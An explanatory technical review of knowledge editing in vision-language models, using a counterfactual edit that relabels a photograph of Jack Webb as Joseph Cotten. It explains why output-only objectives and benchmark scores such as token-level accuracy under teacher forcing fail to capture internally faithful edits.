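# Knowledge editing in vision-language models: output objectives and the case for internal constraints

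## What an edit to a vision-language model is meant to change

Knowledge editing changes one particular thing that a trained AI model has learned, without retraining the whole model. Researchers first developed it for language models, which take in text and produce text. In 2023 they extended it to vision-language models, which take in an image and text and produce text. Many of these edits concern recognition. For example, a model asked who is in a photograph answers with one name before the edit. After the edit, it should answer with another name and otherwise behave as it did before.

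The main practical reason to edit a model is the cost of retraining it. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, argue that retraining may be unaffordable, and that the cheaper option of training further on a few new facts risks overfitting to those facts and forgetting others. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, note that developers may also need to revise a model after release for safety, policy or privacy reasons. For things that rarely appear in training data, such as regional dishes or traditional instruments, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, expect the gains from extra data to shrink as models grow, which would make retraining "an expensive and uncertain fix".

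### From a photograph to an answer

Most of the models in editing experiments consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. One example is LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that appears throughout this literature. Suppose someone gives it a photograph of a man and asks, "Who is the actor featured in this image?"

The photograph goes first to the vision encoder, a 24-layer network called CLIP. In *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), the encoder takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels and produces 576 visual tokens, one for each patch in a 24-by-24 grid of squares 14 pixels on a side. Each token is a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what the patch shows. The language model cannot use these vectors directly, so the projector, a small two-layer network, converts each one into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the vectors that stand for words.

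Language models break text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assign a vector to each. The question about the actor comes to about ten tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how LLaVA then joins the visual and text tokens end to end in a single sequence, which is the language model's entire input.

The language model in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, and each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the sequence. At a given position, it compares that position's vector with those at earlier positions, computes a weight for each, and adds a weighted mixture of the information they hold. The second, an MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small network that transforms the vector at each position independently. Both operations add their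 results to the existing vector, so each position accumulates information from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It outputs one token, perhaps "Jack", appends it to the sequence and runs again to get "Webb".

Shallow layers, those near the input, seem to do different work from deep layers, those near the output. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of earlier research, attention in the shallow layers first gathers information from scattered tokens into an entity representation, a pattern of activity that encodes which person, place or thing the input refers to. MLPs in the middle layers then add facts about that entity, and deeper layers extract the fact needed to answer the question. This account is simplified, and the layer at which recognition happens varies a good deal between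 models. Still, it explains why the location of an edit matters, since a change to the last few layers would, on this account, act after the model has already identified the person in the photograph.

A vision-language model can answer some questions about a picture without identifying a specific entity, such as reporting that a dog is brown without knowing whose dog it is. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) traced how LLaVA answers questions about the colours of animals in images. Shallow layers collect the content of the question at the final position, and attention heads (the parallel units of the attention operation) in deep layers then extract the colour directly from the matching visual tokens.

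Newer models keep much of this layout. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Gemma 3, a 2025 family from Google, as having a vision encoder, a linear projection and a language model, with larger input images averaged down to 256 visual tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says the patch vectors in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL likewise enter the language model's input "like the embedding of any other token". In one exception, tested by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) in *Too Late to Recall*, the language model receives the encoder's output through extra attention blocks. They also put Gemma 3 in a separate class of "native" models, which learn from images and text together from the start of training, whereas LLaVA joins an already trained language model to an already trained encoder.

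### Recognising Jack Webb and knowing about him

Suppose the photograph shows Jack Webb, the American actor and producer who created the police series *Dragnet* and played its detective, Joe Friday. A model that correctly names Joe Friday when asked for the man's best-known role has used two pieces of knowledge, one linking the image to Webb and the other linking Webb to the role.

The first link is an image-entity binding, written (i, e), where i is the image and e is the entity that the model takes it to show. The second is an entity relation, written (e, r, o), where r is a relation such as "best known for playing" and o is its object. *MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on this distinction, treats a fact about an image as the two links combined. For example, the binding (i, Webb) and the relation (Webb, best known for playing, Joe Friday) combine into (i, best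 known for playing, Joe Friday), which no longer includes Webb's name.

Either link can fail, and the two failures need different repairs. Zhang and colleagues call a wrong binding misrecognition and a wrong relation misreading. In their example, a model shown a picture of Lionel Messi mistakes him for Alexis Mac Allister and so answers that he plays for Liverpool. Teaching the model that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami would correct this answer, but the model would still mistake Messi for Mac Allister, and the edit would overwrite the true fact that Mac Allister plays for Liverpool.

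There is good evidence that models can learn far more about things without becoming much better at recognising them. Nikandrou and colleagues tested models on about 1,100 cultural concepts. Some questions gave a concept's name and asked for a description, while others showed an image and asked for the name. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 56.2% on descriptions and 34.6% on recognition, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 77.4% and 36.3%. GPT-5.2, a much stronger closed model, scored 90.5% and 44.6%. The concepts are categories such as instruments and dishes, so these results are not direct evidence about photographs of named people.

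### What a faithful edit would change

Suppose someone edits the model so that it identifies the man in the photograph of Webb as Joseph Cotten, another American actor, who played Holly Martins in *The Third Man*. Wu and colleagues use this case to illustrate their benchmark. Webb is the old entity, e, and Cotten is the new entity, e*. The edit is meant to change (i, e) → (i, e*) and leave every relation as it was, so the edited model should still link Webb to the role of Joe Friday and Cotten to that of Holly Martins.

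The usual statement of the goal is narrower than that. Write f for the model, θ for its parameters before the edit and θ' for its parameters afterwards. Let x be the question "Who is the actor featured in this image?" and y' the target answer, "Joseph Cotten". The edit should then achieve

f(i, x; θ') = y'

while preserving the model's unrelated behaviour. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *VLKEB*, the benchmark from which the Webb case comes, state the goal in the same form. Some editing methods leave the parameters alone and add an external memory or extra text to the input, but the demand on the output is the same. It is a demand about words. Nothing in the equation mentions Webb, Cotten or a binding, and "unrelated" does not settle which other answers ought to follow the change.

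By a stricter standard, an edit is internally faithful when it changes the intended link inside the model, so that every answer depending on that link changes and no others do. In the two-step picture, let b(i) be the entity to which the model binds image i, and let r(e) be its answer to a question about relation r for entity e. Its answer to such a question about the photograph is then r(b(i)). A faithful edit changes b(i) from Webb to Cotten and leaves the function r alone. The model then answers every relational question about the photograph with r(Cotten), but still answers a question that names Webb in words with r(Webb).

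Whether a real network divides this neatly is an empirical question, but the formula gives definite predictions. Most of the cases in the table below come from Wu and colleagues, and a few are new. The "before" column assumes a model that recognises Webb and knows the relevant facts.

| Question | Input | Before the edit | After a faithful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the actor featured in this image? | Photograph of Webb | Jack Webb | Joseph Cotten |
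| Which actor is shown in this picture? | Photograph of Webb | Jack Webb | Joseph Cotten |
| Which role is the man in this image best known for? | Photograph of Webb | Joe Friday | Holly Martins |
| Where did the man in this image die? | Photograph of Webb | West Hollywood | Los Angeles |
| What colour is the man's jacket? | Photograph of Webb | As visible | Unchanged |
| Who is the actor Jack Webb? | Text only | A description of Webb | Unchanged |
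| Which role is Jack Webb best known for? | Text only | Joe Friday | Unchanged |
| Which role is Joseph Cotten best known for? | Text only | Holly Martins | Unchanged |
| What educational institution is represented in the image? | Picture of the University of Florida | University of Florida | Unchanged |

The question about the man's role clearly distinguishes the two actors. The question about where he died distinguishes them less well, because West Hollywood borders Los Angeles and a model might answer "Los Angeles" for either man.

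A faithful edit also adds no new facts about Cotten. If the model never learned where he died, it will not be able to answer that question from the photograph either, and this failure does not show whether the binding worked. A fair test compares the model's answers about the photograph with the same model's answers when the question names Cotten in words.

It is less clear whether the edit should also apply to other photographs of Webb. Read literally, the notation (i, e) → (i, e*) changes the answer for only one image. Benchmarks apply edits more broadly. Huang and colleagues test edits on a second picture of the old entity, taken from a different angle or showing a different appearance, and count the edit as successful there only if the model gives the new name. On this reading, the model should identify anyone who looks like Webb as Cotten. This is a reasonable requirement, since an edit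 tied to the exact pixels of one file would have little use, but it goes beyond the notation.

### Corrective and counterfactual edits

The Webb edit is a counterfactual edit, which replaces a correct answer with a false one so that researchers can test the editing method. A corrective edit replaces a wrong answer with the correct one.

In practice, people want corrective edits, and the first benchmark used them. Cheng and colleagues collected questions and image captions on which existing models did badly. In their opening illustration, a model mistakes a barrier for a ladder, and the edit corrects this. The drawback is that each model needs its own set of edits, because models make different mistakes. Nikandrou and colleagues, who also edit only what a model gets wrong, had 871 edits for the smaller of their two Qwen3-VL models and 796 for a Gemma 3 model.

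Counterfactual edits avoid that problem because the same set of false targets works for every model. Huang and colleagues built theirs from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and relations, in which each entity comes with pictures. They paired entities that share many relations, so an actor replaces another actor. The entities include much more than people. Other cases that Wu and colleagues take from the benchmark replace the Bee Gees with The Clash and the flag of Belgium with the flag of Japan.

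A drawback is that some questions no longer have a correct answer. Nikandrou and colleagues give the example of the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. Once an edit has relabelled pictures of it as "oboe", it is unclear what the model should answer when shown a real oboe. The Webb edit raises the same problem. The model should presumably still identify a genuine photograph of Cotten as Cotten, who would then have two different faces. Nobody can say what the model should answer if asked in words what Jack Webb looked like.

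The two kinds of edit should also generalise differently. After a corrective edit to a photograph of Donald Trump that the model had taken for Joe Biden, other photographs of Trump should yield "Trump", and photographs of Biden should still yield "Biden". After a counterfactual edit from Webb to Cotten, other photographs of Webb should yield "Cotten". The corrective edit makes the model's answer for one image consistent with what it may already know about Trump's face, while the counterfactual edit has to override a correct recognition, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

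Wu and colleagues introduce their work with the corrective Trump case, but the 1,545 edits in their benchmark are counterfactual and come from Huang and colleagues' data. They made those edits to four open models released in 2023: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL. Nikandrou and colleagues made corrective edits to newer models, Qwen3-VL (4 and 8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), but these edits concern cultural categories, not individual people. A difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the models, the kind of edit or what the images show.

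## How current methods are trained to make an edit

Researchers designed most of these methods for text-only language models between 2021 and 2023. Cheng and colleagues adapted them to vision-language models, Huang and colleagues ran them on a wider set of models, and Wu and colleagues built their experiments on Huang's code. Much of the evidence about faithful editing therefore comes from one set of related implementations.

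Fine-tuning, Knowledge Editor (KE) and MEND change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. SERAC and in-context knowledge editing (IKE) leave the weights alone. SERAC changes which model answers a question, and IKE changes the text that comes before the question. All five methods have much the same objective, which is easiest to see in the loss.

### A loss built from word probabilities

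A loss is a single number that training tries to lower. For the edit that relabels the photograph of Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten, the basic loss is

L_edit = −log p(y' | i, x; θ')

where p is the probability that the edited model gives to the target answer y' when it receives the photograph i and the question x. The model outputs one token at a time, so this probability is a product. Treat "Joseph" and "Cotten" as one token each. If the model gives "Joseph" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "Cotten" a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4 and the loss is about 0.92. It falls to zero only if the model is certain of both tokens. When the training code works out the second probability, it feeds in the correct first token, whatever the model would have produced by itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

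A model that answered "Joseph Cotten" to every question would have a perfect score on this loss. Methods that train an editor in advance therefore add terms for reworded inputs and for unrelated ones:

L = −c_edit Σ log p(y' | i', x'; θ') + c_loc Σ KL( p(· | u; θ) ‖ p(· | u; θ') )

The first sum runs over variants of the edited input, such as a rewording of the question or a second photograph of Webb. The second runs over unrelated inputs u, some text-only and some with images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The KL term penalises the edit for shifting the model's word probabilities on unrelated questions, even when the top answer stays the same. Cheng and colleagues took their unrelated text questions from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge set, and their unrelated image questions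 from OK-VQA. For the editors that need training, Wu and colleagues list weights of 0.1 on the edit terms and 1.0 on the locality term.

Like the stated goal of an edit, this loss concerns only words. It includes none of the model's internal vectors, not even the entity representation. Huang and colleagues drew the unrelated text questions at random from Natural Questions and the unrelated images from entities outside the edits. A question such as "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" would therefore be included only by chance, and no term in the loss specifically preserves its answer.

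### Fine-tuning one component

Fine-tuning needs no preparation. Each edit starts by computing the gradient of L_edit, the direction in the space of weights that raises the loss fastest, and moving the weights a small step the opposite way. This is repeated a few times. On LLaVA-1.5, Wu and colleagues take ten steps and change only two weight matrices, both in the MLP of layer 31. After the edit, the model runs exactly as before, but with those two matrices changed.

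Plain fine-tuning has no locality term. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also tested a version with one, on text-only models. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, adding the term reduced the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts general text) from 0.195 to 0.026, but it also lowered the edit success rate from 0.55 to 0.40. This version needed access to the training set at edit time, which someone correcting a deployed model may not have.

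Layer 31 is the last of LLaVA's 32 layers, which are numbered from 0, and the MLP is the last operation in that layer. No attention operation follows, so the edit can change only how the model turns the vector already at the final position into word probabilities. It cannot change what the earlier layers took from the photograph to build that vector. Once the model has output "Joseph", the word is fed back as input and can affect later processing, but that effect comes from the output word rather than from any change to recognition.

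Fine-tuning can also act on the vision side. Wu and colleagues fine-tune LLaVA's projector for ten steps. In MiniGPT-4 they edit the Q-Former, a small network between the vision encoder and the language model, and in Qwen-VL they edit the last block of the vision encoder. Questions without an image bypass these components, so the edited model answers them exactly as the original would, but every image passes through them, including pictures unrelated to Webb.

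Editing the projector is closer to editing recognition in one sense, because the change comes before the language model has processed anything. But the loss is still −log p("Joseph Cotten"), computed from the output of 32 frozen layers. Training adjusts the projector until those layers output the name. Visual tokens that trigger the name satisfy this loss equally well whether or not they resemble the ones a real photograph of Cotten would produce. Cheng and colleagues found the vision side harder to edit and suggested a related reason: a change to the last language layer alters the output directly, whereas a change on the vision side alters only the language model's input.

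### Networks that predict the weight change

KE and MEND replace the repeated gradient steps with a second network, the editor, which is trained in advance to turn a requested edit into a single weight change. Huang and colleagues supply 5,000 training edits. For each one, the editor outputs a weight change, which is applied to the vision-language model, and the loss measures how well the altered model does. Training then updates the editor to reduce this loss and restores the vision-language model's original weights. Once trained, the editor runs once per edit, and the edited model then answers questions without it.

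De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced KE. Its editor is a recurrent network that reads the question, the old answer and the new answer as text and condenses them into one vector. From that vector, small networks compute the change to each weight matrix W:

ΔW = σ(η) · ( α ⊙ ∇L + β )

Here ∇L is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. The matrix α scales each of its entries, β adds a shift that does not depend on the gradient, and σ(η) is a number between 0 and 1 that lets the editor leave a weight matrix almost unchanged. De Cao and colleagues also tried an editor without the gradient and found that it learned far too slowly. In the vision-language version, the recurrent network still takes only text as input, so information about the photograph reaches KE only through the gradient.

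KE's training objective treats locality as a constraint rather than a penalty. The editor must make the new answer likely for the question and its paraphrases while keeping the KL divergence on other inputs below a margin m. The paraphrases appear only in the loss, not in the editor's input, so the editor has to learn changes that carry over to other wordings. Whenever more than 90% of edits succeed on validation data, training multiplies m by 0.8, which tightens the constraint as the editor improves.

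Wu and colleagues report a different configuration for KE. They list the constraint as an L2 norm, which in the original definition measures how far the weights move rather than how far the outputs do. De Cao and colleagues had argued against that choice because a tiny change in weights can alter a model's outputs on many inputs. Huang and colleagues, whose code Wu's group used, likewise write that KE lacks MEND's locality constraint during training. KE's locality scores in these experiments may therefore understate what the original method can do. A norm on the weights does constrain the inside of the model, but it limits only the size of the change. A small enough change satisfies it whether the change rebinds Webb's photograph or corrupts the model's knowledge of him.

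MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues' 2021 paper, drops the recurrent network and works directly on the gradient. The gradient's size makes this difficult. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has a gradient of about 16.8 million numbers. Even a single-layer editor that took in all of them and returned two vectors of 4,096 numbers each would need about 137 billion parameters, around twenty times as many as the model it edits.

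MEND avoids this because the gradient has a simple structure. At any one position in the sequence, the gradient of a weight matrix is a rank-1 matrix, δuᵀ, where u is the input the weight matrix received at that position and δ is how the loss would respond to a change in each of its outputs. Each entry of the gradient is one element of δ times one element of u, so the editor needs only the two vectors, or 8,192 numbers for the matrix above.

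A toy case shows what the editor can do with them. Take a matrix with three inputs and two outputs, and let

u = (1, 0, 2) and δ = (1, −1).

The gradient then has the rows (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, −2). One step of fine-tuning subtracts a fraction of it, say a tenth, from the weights. This shifts the output for any input v by −0.1 × (u·v) × δ, where u·v is the sum of the products of matching elements. For the edited question, u·u = 5 and the output shifts by (−0.5, 0.5), which is the change the edit is meant to make. But for an unrelated question whose input to this matrix is v = (0, 0, 1), u·v = 2, so its output also shifts, by (−0.2, 0.2).

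MEND takes u and δ and returns two new vectors of the same lengths. If it keeps δ and replaces u with (5, 0, 0), the new update has the rows (5, 0, 0) and (−5, 0, 0). The output for the edited question still shifts by (−0.5, 0.5), because (5, 0, 0)·(1, 0, 2) = 5. The output for the unrelated question no longer shifts, because (5, 0, 0)·(0, 0, 1) = 0. Roughly, the first vector determines which inputs the edit affects, and the second determines how it changes their outputs. A real prompt has hundreds of positions, so MEND transforms the pair of vectors at each one and adds up the resulting updates.

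Before training, MEND returns u and δ unchanged, so its edit is an ordinary fine-tuning step. It learns better replacements only from the loss, which Mitchell and colleagues define as 0.1 times the negative log-probability of the target for an equivalent question, plus the KL divergence on an unrelated one. The editor has plenty of information about internal activity, since u is an activation vector, but training rewards any use of that information that produces the right words. If the easiest way to get "Joseph Cotten" is to attach that name to whatever internal pattern stands for Webb, the loss does not discourage it.

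### Methods that leave the weights alone

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which stores each edit as text in a memory and adds two networks alongside the original model. A scope classifier estimates the probability that a stored edit applies to a new question. A counterfactual model answers questions as if the stored edit were true.

Making an edit only adds an entry to the memory. When a question arrives, the classifier compares it with every stored edit and picks the one with the highest score β. If β is below 0.5, the original model answers. Otherwise, the counterfactual model receives both the question and the selected edit, and answers instead.

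The two networks train separately. Given an edit and a question, the classifier learns to output 1 if the question is in scope and 0 if it is not. The counterfactual model minimises the negative log-probability of the correct edited answer. The classifier's loss is the only one so far that is not computed from the words of an answer, but it too depends entirely on labelled inputs and not on how the original model processes them.

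For vision-language models, Huang and colleagues built SERAC's classifier from BERT, a text-only network, and used a copy of each model's language model (or, for BLIP-2, a smaller relative of it) as the counterfactual model. The question "Who is the actor featured in this image?" is worded much the same whether the picture shows Webb or someone else, and they think this similarity is why SERAC tends to override the original model on unrelated pictures. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later variant, MSCKE, whose classifier uses both the image and the text.

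IKE puts the edit into the prompt as a "new fact", preceded by worked examples of how to use such facts, and needs no new weights or networks. According to *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), "copy" examples restate a new fact, "update" examples apply it to a reworded question, and "retain" examples leave a similar but separate fact alone. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from text-only editing in which the copy line states that Andrey Malakhov, a Russian television presenter, spoke French.

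Huang and colleagues retrieve 32 examples for each edit from the training set, choosing those whose text is most similar to it. For the Webb edit, the prompt would then contain the line "New Fact: Who is the actor featured in this image? Joseph Cotten" before whatever the user asks, related or not, so the prompt always includes the target name. Cheng and colleagues state IKE's aim as maximising the probability of the target answer given the question, the new fact and the examples. This aim is still about words, although it describes the purpose of the prompt rather than a loss to minimise, since no training takes place.

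VICE, a recent version from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), also keeps the model frozen, but adds to each example a written summary of the relevant evidence in its image, so the model receives a description of what in the picture justifies the new answer. It uses separate update and retain examples for text changes and image changes, and decides for each question whether the edit applies. However, the summary is still text in the prompt, and the examples still teach by pairing questions with answers.

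SERAC and IKE are designed to leave the original weights, and the binding stored in them, unchanged. Without SERAC's memory or IKE's prompt, the model would identify Webb as before. While an IKE prompt is present, it may still change how the model processes the photograph, because the text and the visual tokens share one sequence. SERAC cannot have this effect on the original model, which takes no part in answering an in-scope question.

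### Default edit locations on LLaVA-1.5

The table gives the settings that Wu and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 in EC-Bench, their 2026 benchmark.

| Method | What it changes | Training in advance | At edit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side | MLP in layer 31 | None | 10 gradient steps |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | Projector | None | 10 gradient steps |
| KE | MLPs in layers 29–31 | 30,000 updates | One predicted change |
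| MEND | MLPs in layers 29–31 | Up to 50,000 iterations | One transformed gradient |
| SERAC | Nothing in the original model | Up to 50,000 iterations | Store the edit |
| IKE | Nothing in the original model | None | Add text to the prompt |

Wu and colleagues also list layers 29 to 31 for SERAC, but Huang and colleagues describe the trained layers as part of the separate counterfactual model. In EC-Bench, the same deep layers are the default for the other three models, which also date from 2023, so these settings don't show where people edit newer models.

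The practice of editing the last three layers seems to come from text-only work. In the MEND experiments, Mitchell and colleagues edited the MLPs in the last three blocks of GPT-style models, and layers 29 to 31 are the last three of LLaVA's 32. No one appears to have picked these layers because a vision-language model recognises people there. On the two-stage account that Wu and colleagues favour, recognition is complete well before layer 29. KE and MEND have only slightly more room to affect later computation than fine-tuning at layer 31, since attention in layers 30 and 31 can pick up changes made in layer 29.

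In the original version of KE, the editor learned which parts of the network to change. Its updates were concentrated in a small set of components, which were not the ones with the largest gradients. De Cao and colleagues suggested using KE to probe where a model stores its facts. The adaptation to vision-language models confines KE to three layers, which rules out that use and prevents the editor from finding a location earlier in the network.

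### Two methods that use hidden states

*Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) introduced UniKE, which combines a weight edit with an in-context edit. Part of its training does use the model's internals. Pan, Fan and colleagues developed UniKE because weight edits tended to preserve unrelated answers but generalise poorly, in-context edits did the reverse, and simply using both at once kept the faults of each.

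Their solution treats both kinds of edit as additions to a memory of keys and values. An MLP already works somewhat like one. Its first matrix compares the incoming vector with a set of stored keys, and its second returns a mixture of values, weighted by how well each key matched. UniKE adds a few extra keys and values, so the output for a vector q becomes

MLP_edit(q) = MLP(q) + o_extra V_extra

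where o_extra records how strongly q matches the new keys and V_extra holds the new values. The original keys and values stay as they were.

For the in-context half, UniKE skips the prompt. It runs example questions and answers through the model beforehand and stores the resulting hidden states, the vectors at chosen positions. When a question arrives, it retrieves the stored states most similar to the current one and blends them into the output of attention:

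attention output = α h_input + (1 − α) h_know

Here h_input is the output attention would produce without the stored examples, h_know comes from those examples, and α sets the balance between the two. This mimics the effect of putting the examples in the prompt, but its strength can be adjusted.

The training signal that goes beyond outputs is computed from these hidden states. Pan and colleagues collect questions that the model gets wrong. They run the model on each question twice, once with the true answer appended and once with the model's own false answer, and take the hidden state at the last token each time. Two small encoders then map these states into a "truthfulness" space and a "semantic" space. In the truthfulness space, a contrastive loss pulls together states from true answers and pushes them away from states from false ones. In the semantic space, the two states from the same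 question belong together. The semantic space helps UniKE choose relevant examples, and the truthfulness space gives a direction for steering the weight edit.

UniKE's training refers to internal states, which none of the older methods' losses do. But the states are labelled only "true answer" or "false answer", and no label records which entity the model has taken the image to show. The states also come from the end of an input that already contains the answer, so they could differ simply because the answers do. Steering an edit towards the states associated with true answers might help it generalise, but it does not test or enforce a change from (i, Webb) to (i, Cotten).

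Li and colleagues define edit-scoped generalization as the requirement that an edit carry over to every input within its intended meaning, across both text and images, and have no effect outside it. This is close to the idea of a faithful edit, and they show that the usual measure of success does not capture it. They applied M-ORE, an existing editor, to LLaVA-1.5 and looked only at edits that had succeeded on the original request. Of these, 62.2% also generalised properly. Another 28.6% failed on in-scope variants, 7.2% affected unrelated inputs, and 2.0% did both. To count as proper, an edit had to score at least 0.8 on generality and 0.95 on locality, so the percentages depend on those cut-offs.

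Their own editor, ScopeEdit, handles a stream of edits one after another. It builds on an update rule that earlier online editors share:

ΔW = −η g (I + C)⁻¹

where g is the gradient, η is a step size, I is the identity matrix and C summarises the activation vectors that earlier edits and a small sample of unrelated inputs produced at the same weight matrix. The last factor shrinks the update along directions that those inputs used. Return to the toy gradient with rows (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, −2). If the only vector on record is (0, 0, 3), then C has a 9 in its bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere, and the rule divides the third column by 10. The rows become (1, 0, 0.2) and (−1, 0, −0.2), and the unrelated input (0, 0, 1) now feels a tenth of the effect.

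ScopeEdit then splits the update into two branches. One is always active and stores the correction separately for each modality. The other spreads the correction between text and images, and is active only when the visual and textual evidence are similar in direction and strength.

Internal activations thus determine how ScopeEdit writes an edit, much more explicitly than in MEND, but the model's outputs still define what counts as a good edit. The loss that supplies g is the expected value of −log p(y | image, question), the same as for plain fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues also define generality and locality through outputs. In support of the design, they cite their finding that the strongest internal responses to an edit occur in deep language layers. This finding shows where the effects of M-ORE's edits appear, but the model may well recognise the pictured thing somewhere else.

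A few other methods also choose or constrain the edit location, among them VisEdit, DualEdit, MULTEDIT and adversarial subspace alignment.

### The case for training on outputs

De Cao and colleagues define a successful edit by the model's predictions, which anyone can check, because a language model's knowledge is "typically opaque to us". It is spread across many parameters and components, so nobody can point to the fact that needs changing. Under their definition, the edited model's prediction should differ from the original's only if the revised fact bears on the input. They measure how often the edit works, how often other predictions stay the same, how often paraphrases agree, and how much performance on the original task drops. An objective about entity representations would first need a reliable way to find them.

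Output objectives are also attractive because they can be used across different models. Mitchell and colleagues applied MEND to four families of language model, T5, GPT, BERT and BART, without a theory of how any of them stores facts. With SERAC, they went further and argued for editors that need no access to the base model's parameters, so that one trained editor can serve several models. An internal objective would have to be worked out again for each architecture, and the layer where recognition happens varies between models.

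Another reason to train on outputs is that users see them. MEND aims to let developers and end users correct wrong outputs while leaving the rest of the model intact. De Cao and colleagues point out that a company may have analysed and tested a deployed model's predictions at length, and may rely on its probabilities in later steps of a pipeline. If both stay as they were, the company does not have to repeat that work. For this purpose the outputs are what matter, and constraining the weights is a poor substitute because nearby weights do not guarantee similar behaviour.

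This is a good argument against limiting how far the weights move, but a weaker one against constraining activations, which none of these papers tested as an alternative. Wu and colleagues object that current objectives typically require only that the model produce the correct string on given samples, so they do not constrain how the model arrives at it.

Part of the problem, though, is the choice of training samples. An output-level loss could include the question "Which role is the man in this image best known for?" with the target "Holly Martins", and an edit that changed only the name would then score badly. SERAC's original training on text included similar questions. After an edit making Boris Johnson the UK's prime minister, the in-scope questions included where he was prime minister and whether Theresa May held the post. The vision-language version is trained without such questions,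 because the benchmark of Huang and colleagues keeps its questions about related facts for evaluation and has none in the 5,000 training edits. They suggest that adding such questions to training might help.

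## What the standard benchmarks score and report

Benchmarks report six scores, which have changed little since 2023. Each is the share of test questions that an edited model passes, averaged over many edits. The scores differ in what the model receives and in what counts as a pass. One of them, portability, uses questions about facts related to the edited one.

### The six scores

Reliability is

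M_rel = E[ 1{ f(i, x; θ') = y' } ]

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it does not, and E averages over the edits in the test set. The other scores keep this form and change the condition. In the table, x_r is a rewording of the edit question, i_r is another picture of the same entity, u is an unrelated question, i_u is an unrelated picture, and x_p is a question about a related fact whose answer is y_p.

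| Score | Condition for a pass | Test for the edit from Webb to Cotten |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | f(i, x; θ') = y' | The edited photograph, with "Who is the actor featured in this image?" Target: Joseph Cotten |
| Text generality | f(i, x_r; θ') = y' | The same photograph, with "Which actor is shown in this picture?" Target: Joseph Cotten |
| Image generality | f(i_r, x; θ') = y' | Another photograph of Webb, with the original question. Target: Joseph Cotten |
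| Text locality | f(u; θ') = f(u; θ) | No image, with a question such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Target: the answer before the edit |
| Image locality | f(i_u, u; θ') = f(i_u, u; θ) | A picture of the University of Florida, with "What educational institution is represented in the image?" Target: the answer before the edit |
| Portability | f(i, x_p; θ') = y_p | The edited photograph, with "Where did the person associated with the individual in the picture pass away?" Target: Los Angeles |

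The question about Peru is only an illustration. The others come from the Webb case as Wu and colleagues give it.

Neither locality condition compares the output with a correct answer. *ComprehendEdit* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2024) points out that locality measures whether outputs stay consistent, and the original output may have been wrong. A model that mistook the University of Florida for another university before the edit gets full marks for repeating the mistake afterward. This is reasonable for a measure of side effects, but a high locality score does not show that the outputs are accurate.

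### Partial credit and teacher forcing

The formulas suggest that an answer either passes or fails. Exact match works that way, since the output must equal the target in full. Most published scores use token-level accuracy instead, which gives credit for each correct token. Wu and colleagues define it as

acc = (1/L) Σ_t 1{ argmax_w p(w | input, y'_1 … y'_(t−1)) = y'_t }

where L is the number of tokens in the target, y'_t is the token at position t, and argmax picks the token that the model considers most probable.

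The terms y'_1 … y'_(t−1) mean that the test uses teacher forcing, just as training does. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes, the test appends the whole correct answer to the question and reads the model's prediction at every position in one pass, so a wrong prediction for the first token doesn't affect the prediction for the second.

One edit in Wu and colleagues' data relabels a picture of County Tipperary as County Waterford. The question is "What Irish county is depicted in the image?" If an unedited model correctly answers "County Tipperary", its score against the new target, counting each word as one token, is as follows.

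| Position | Correct words already supplied | Model's prediction | Target | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | County | County | 1 |
| 2 | County | Tipperary | Waterford | 0 |

The model scores 50% even though the edit has not happened, whereas exact match would give it 0. Token boundaries can inflate the score further. If the tokenizer splits "Waterford" into "Water" and "ford", the test supplies "County Water" before the third prediction, and almost any language model will continue with "ford". The unedited model then scores 67%.

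This kind of credit probably explains most of the scores that unedited models get in Wu and colleagues' experiments: 32.4% for LLaVA-1.5, 29.4% for MiniGPT-4 and 25.4% for Qwen-VL. The targets are deliberately false, so the models should almost never produce one in full. A reliability of 99% on LLaVA after editing is still a large gain, but the baseline is effectively about 32% rather than zero.

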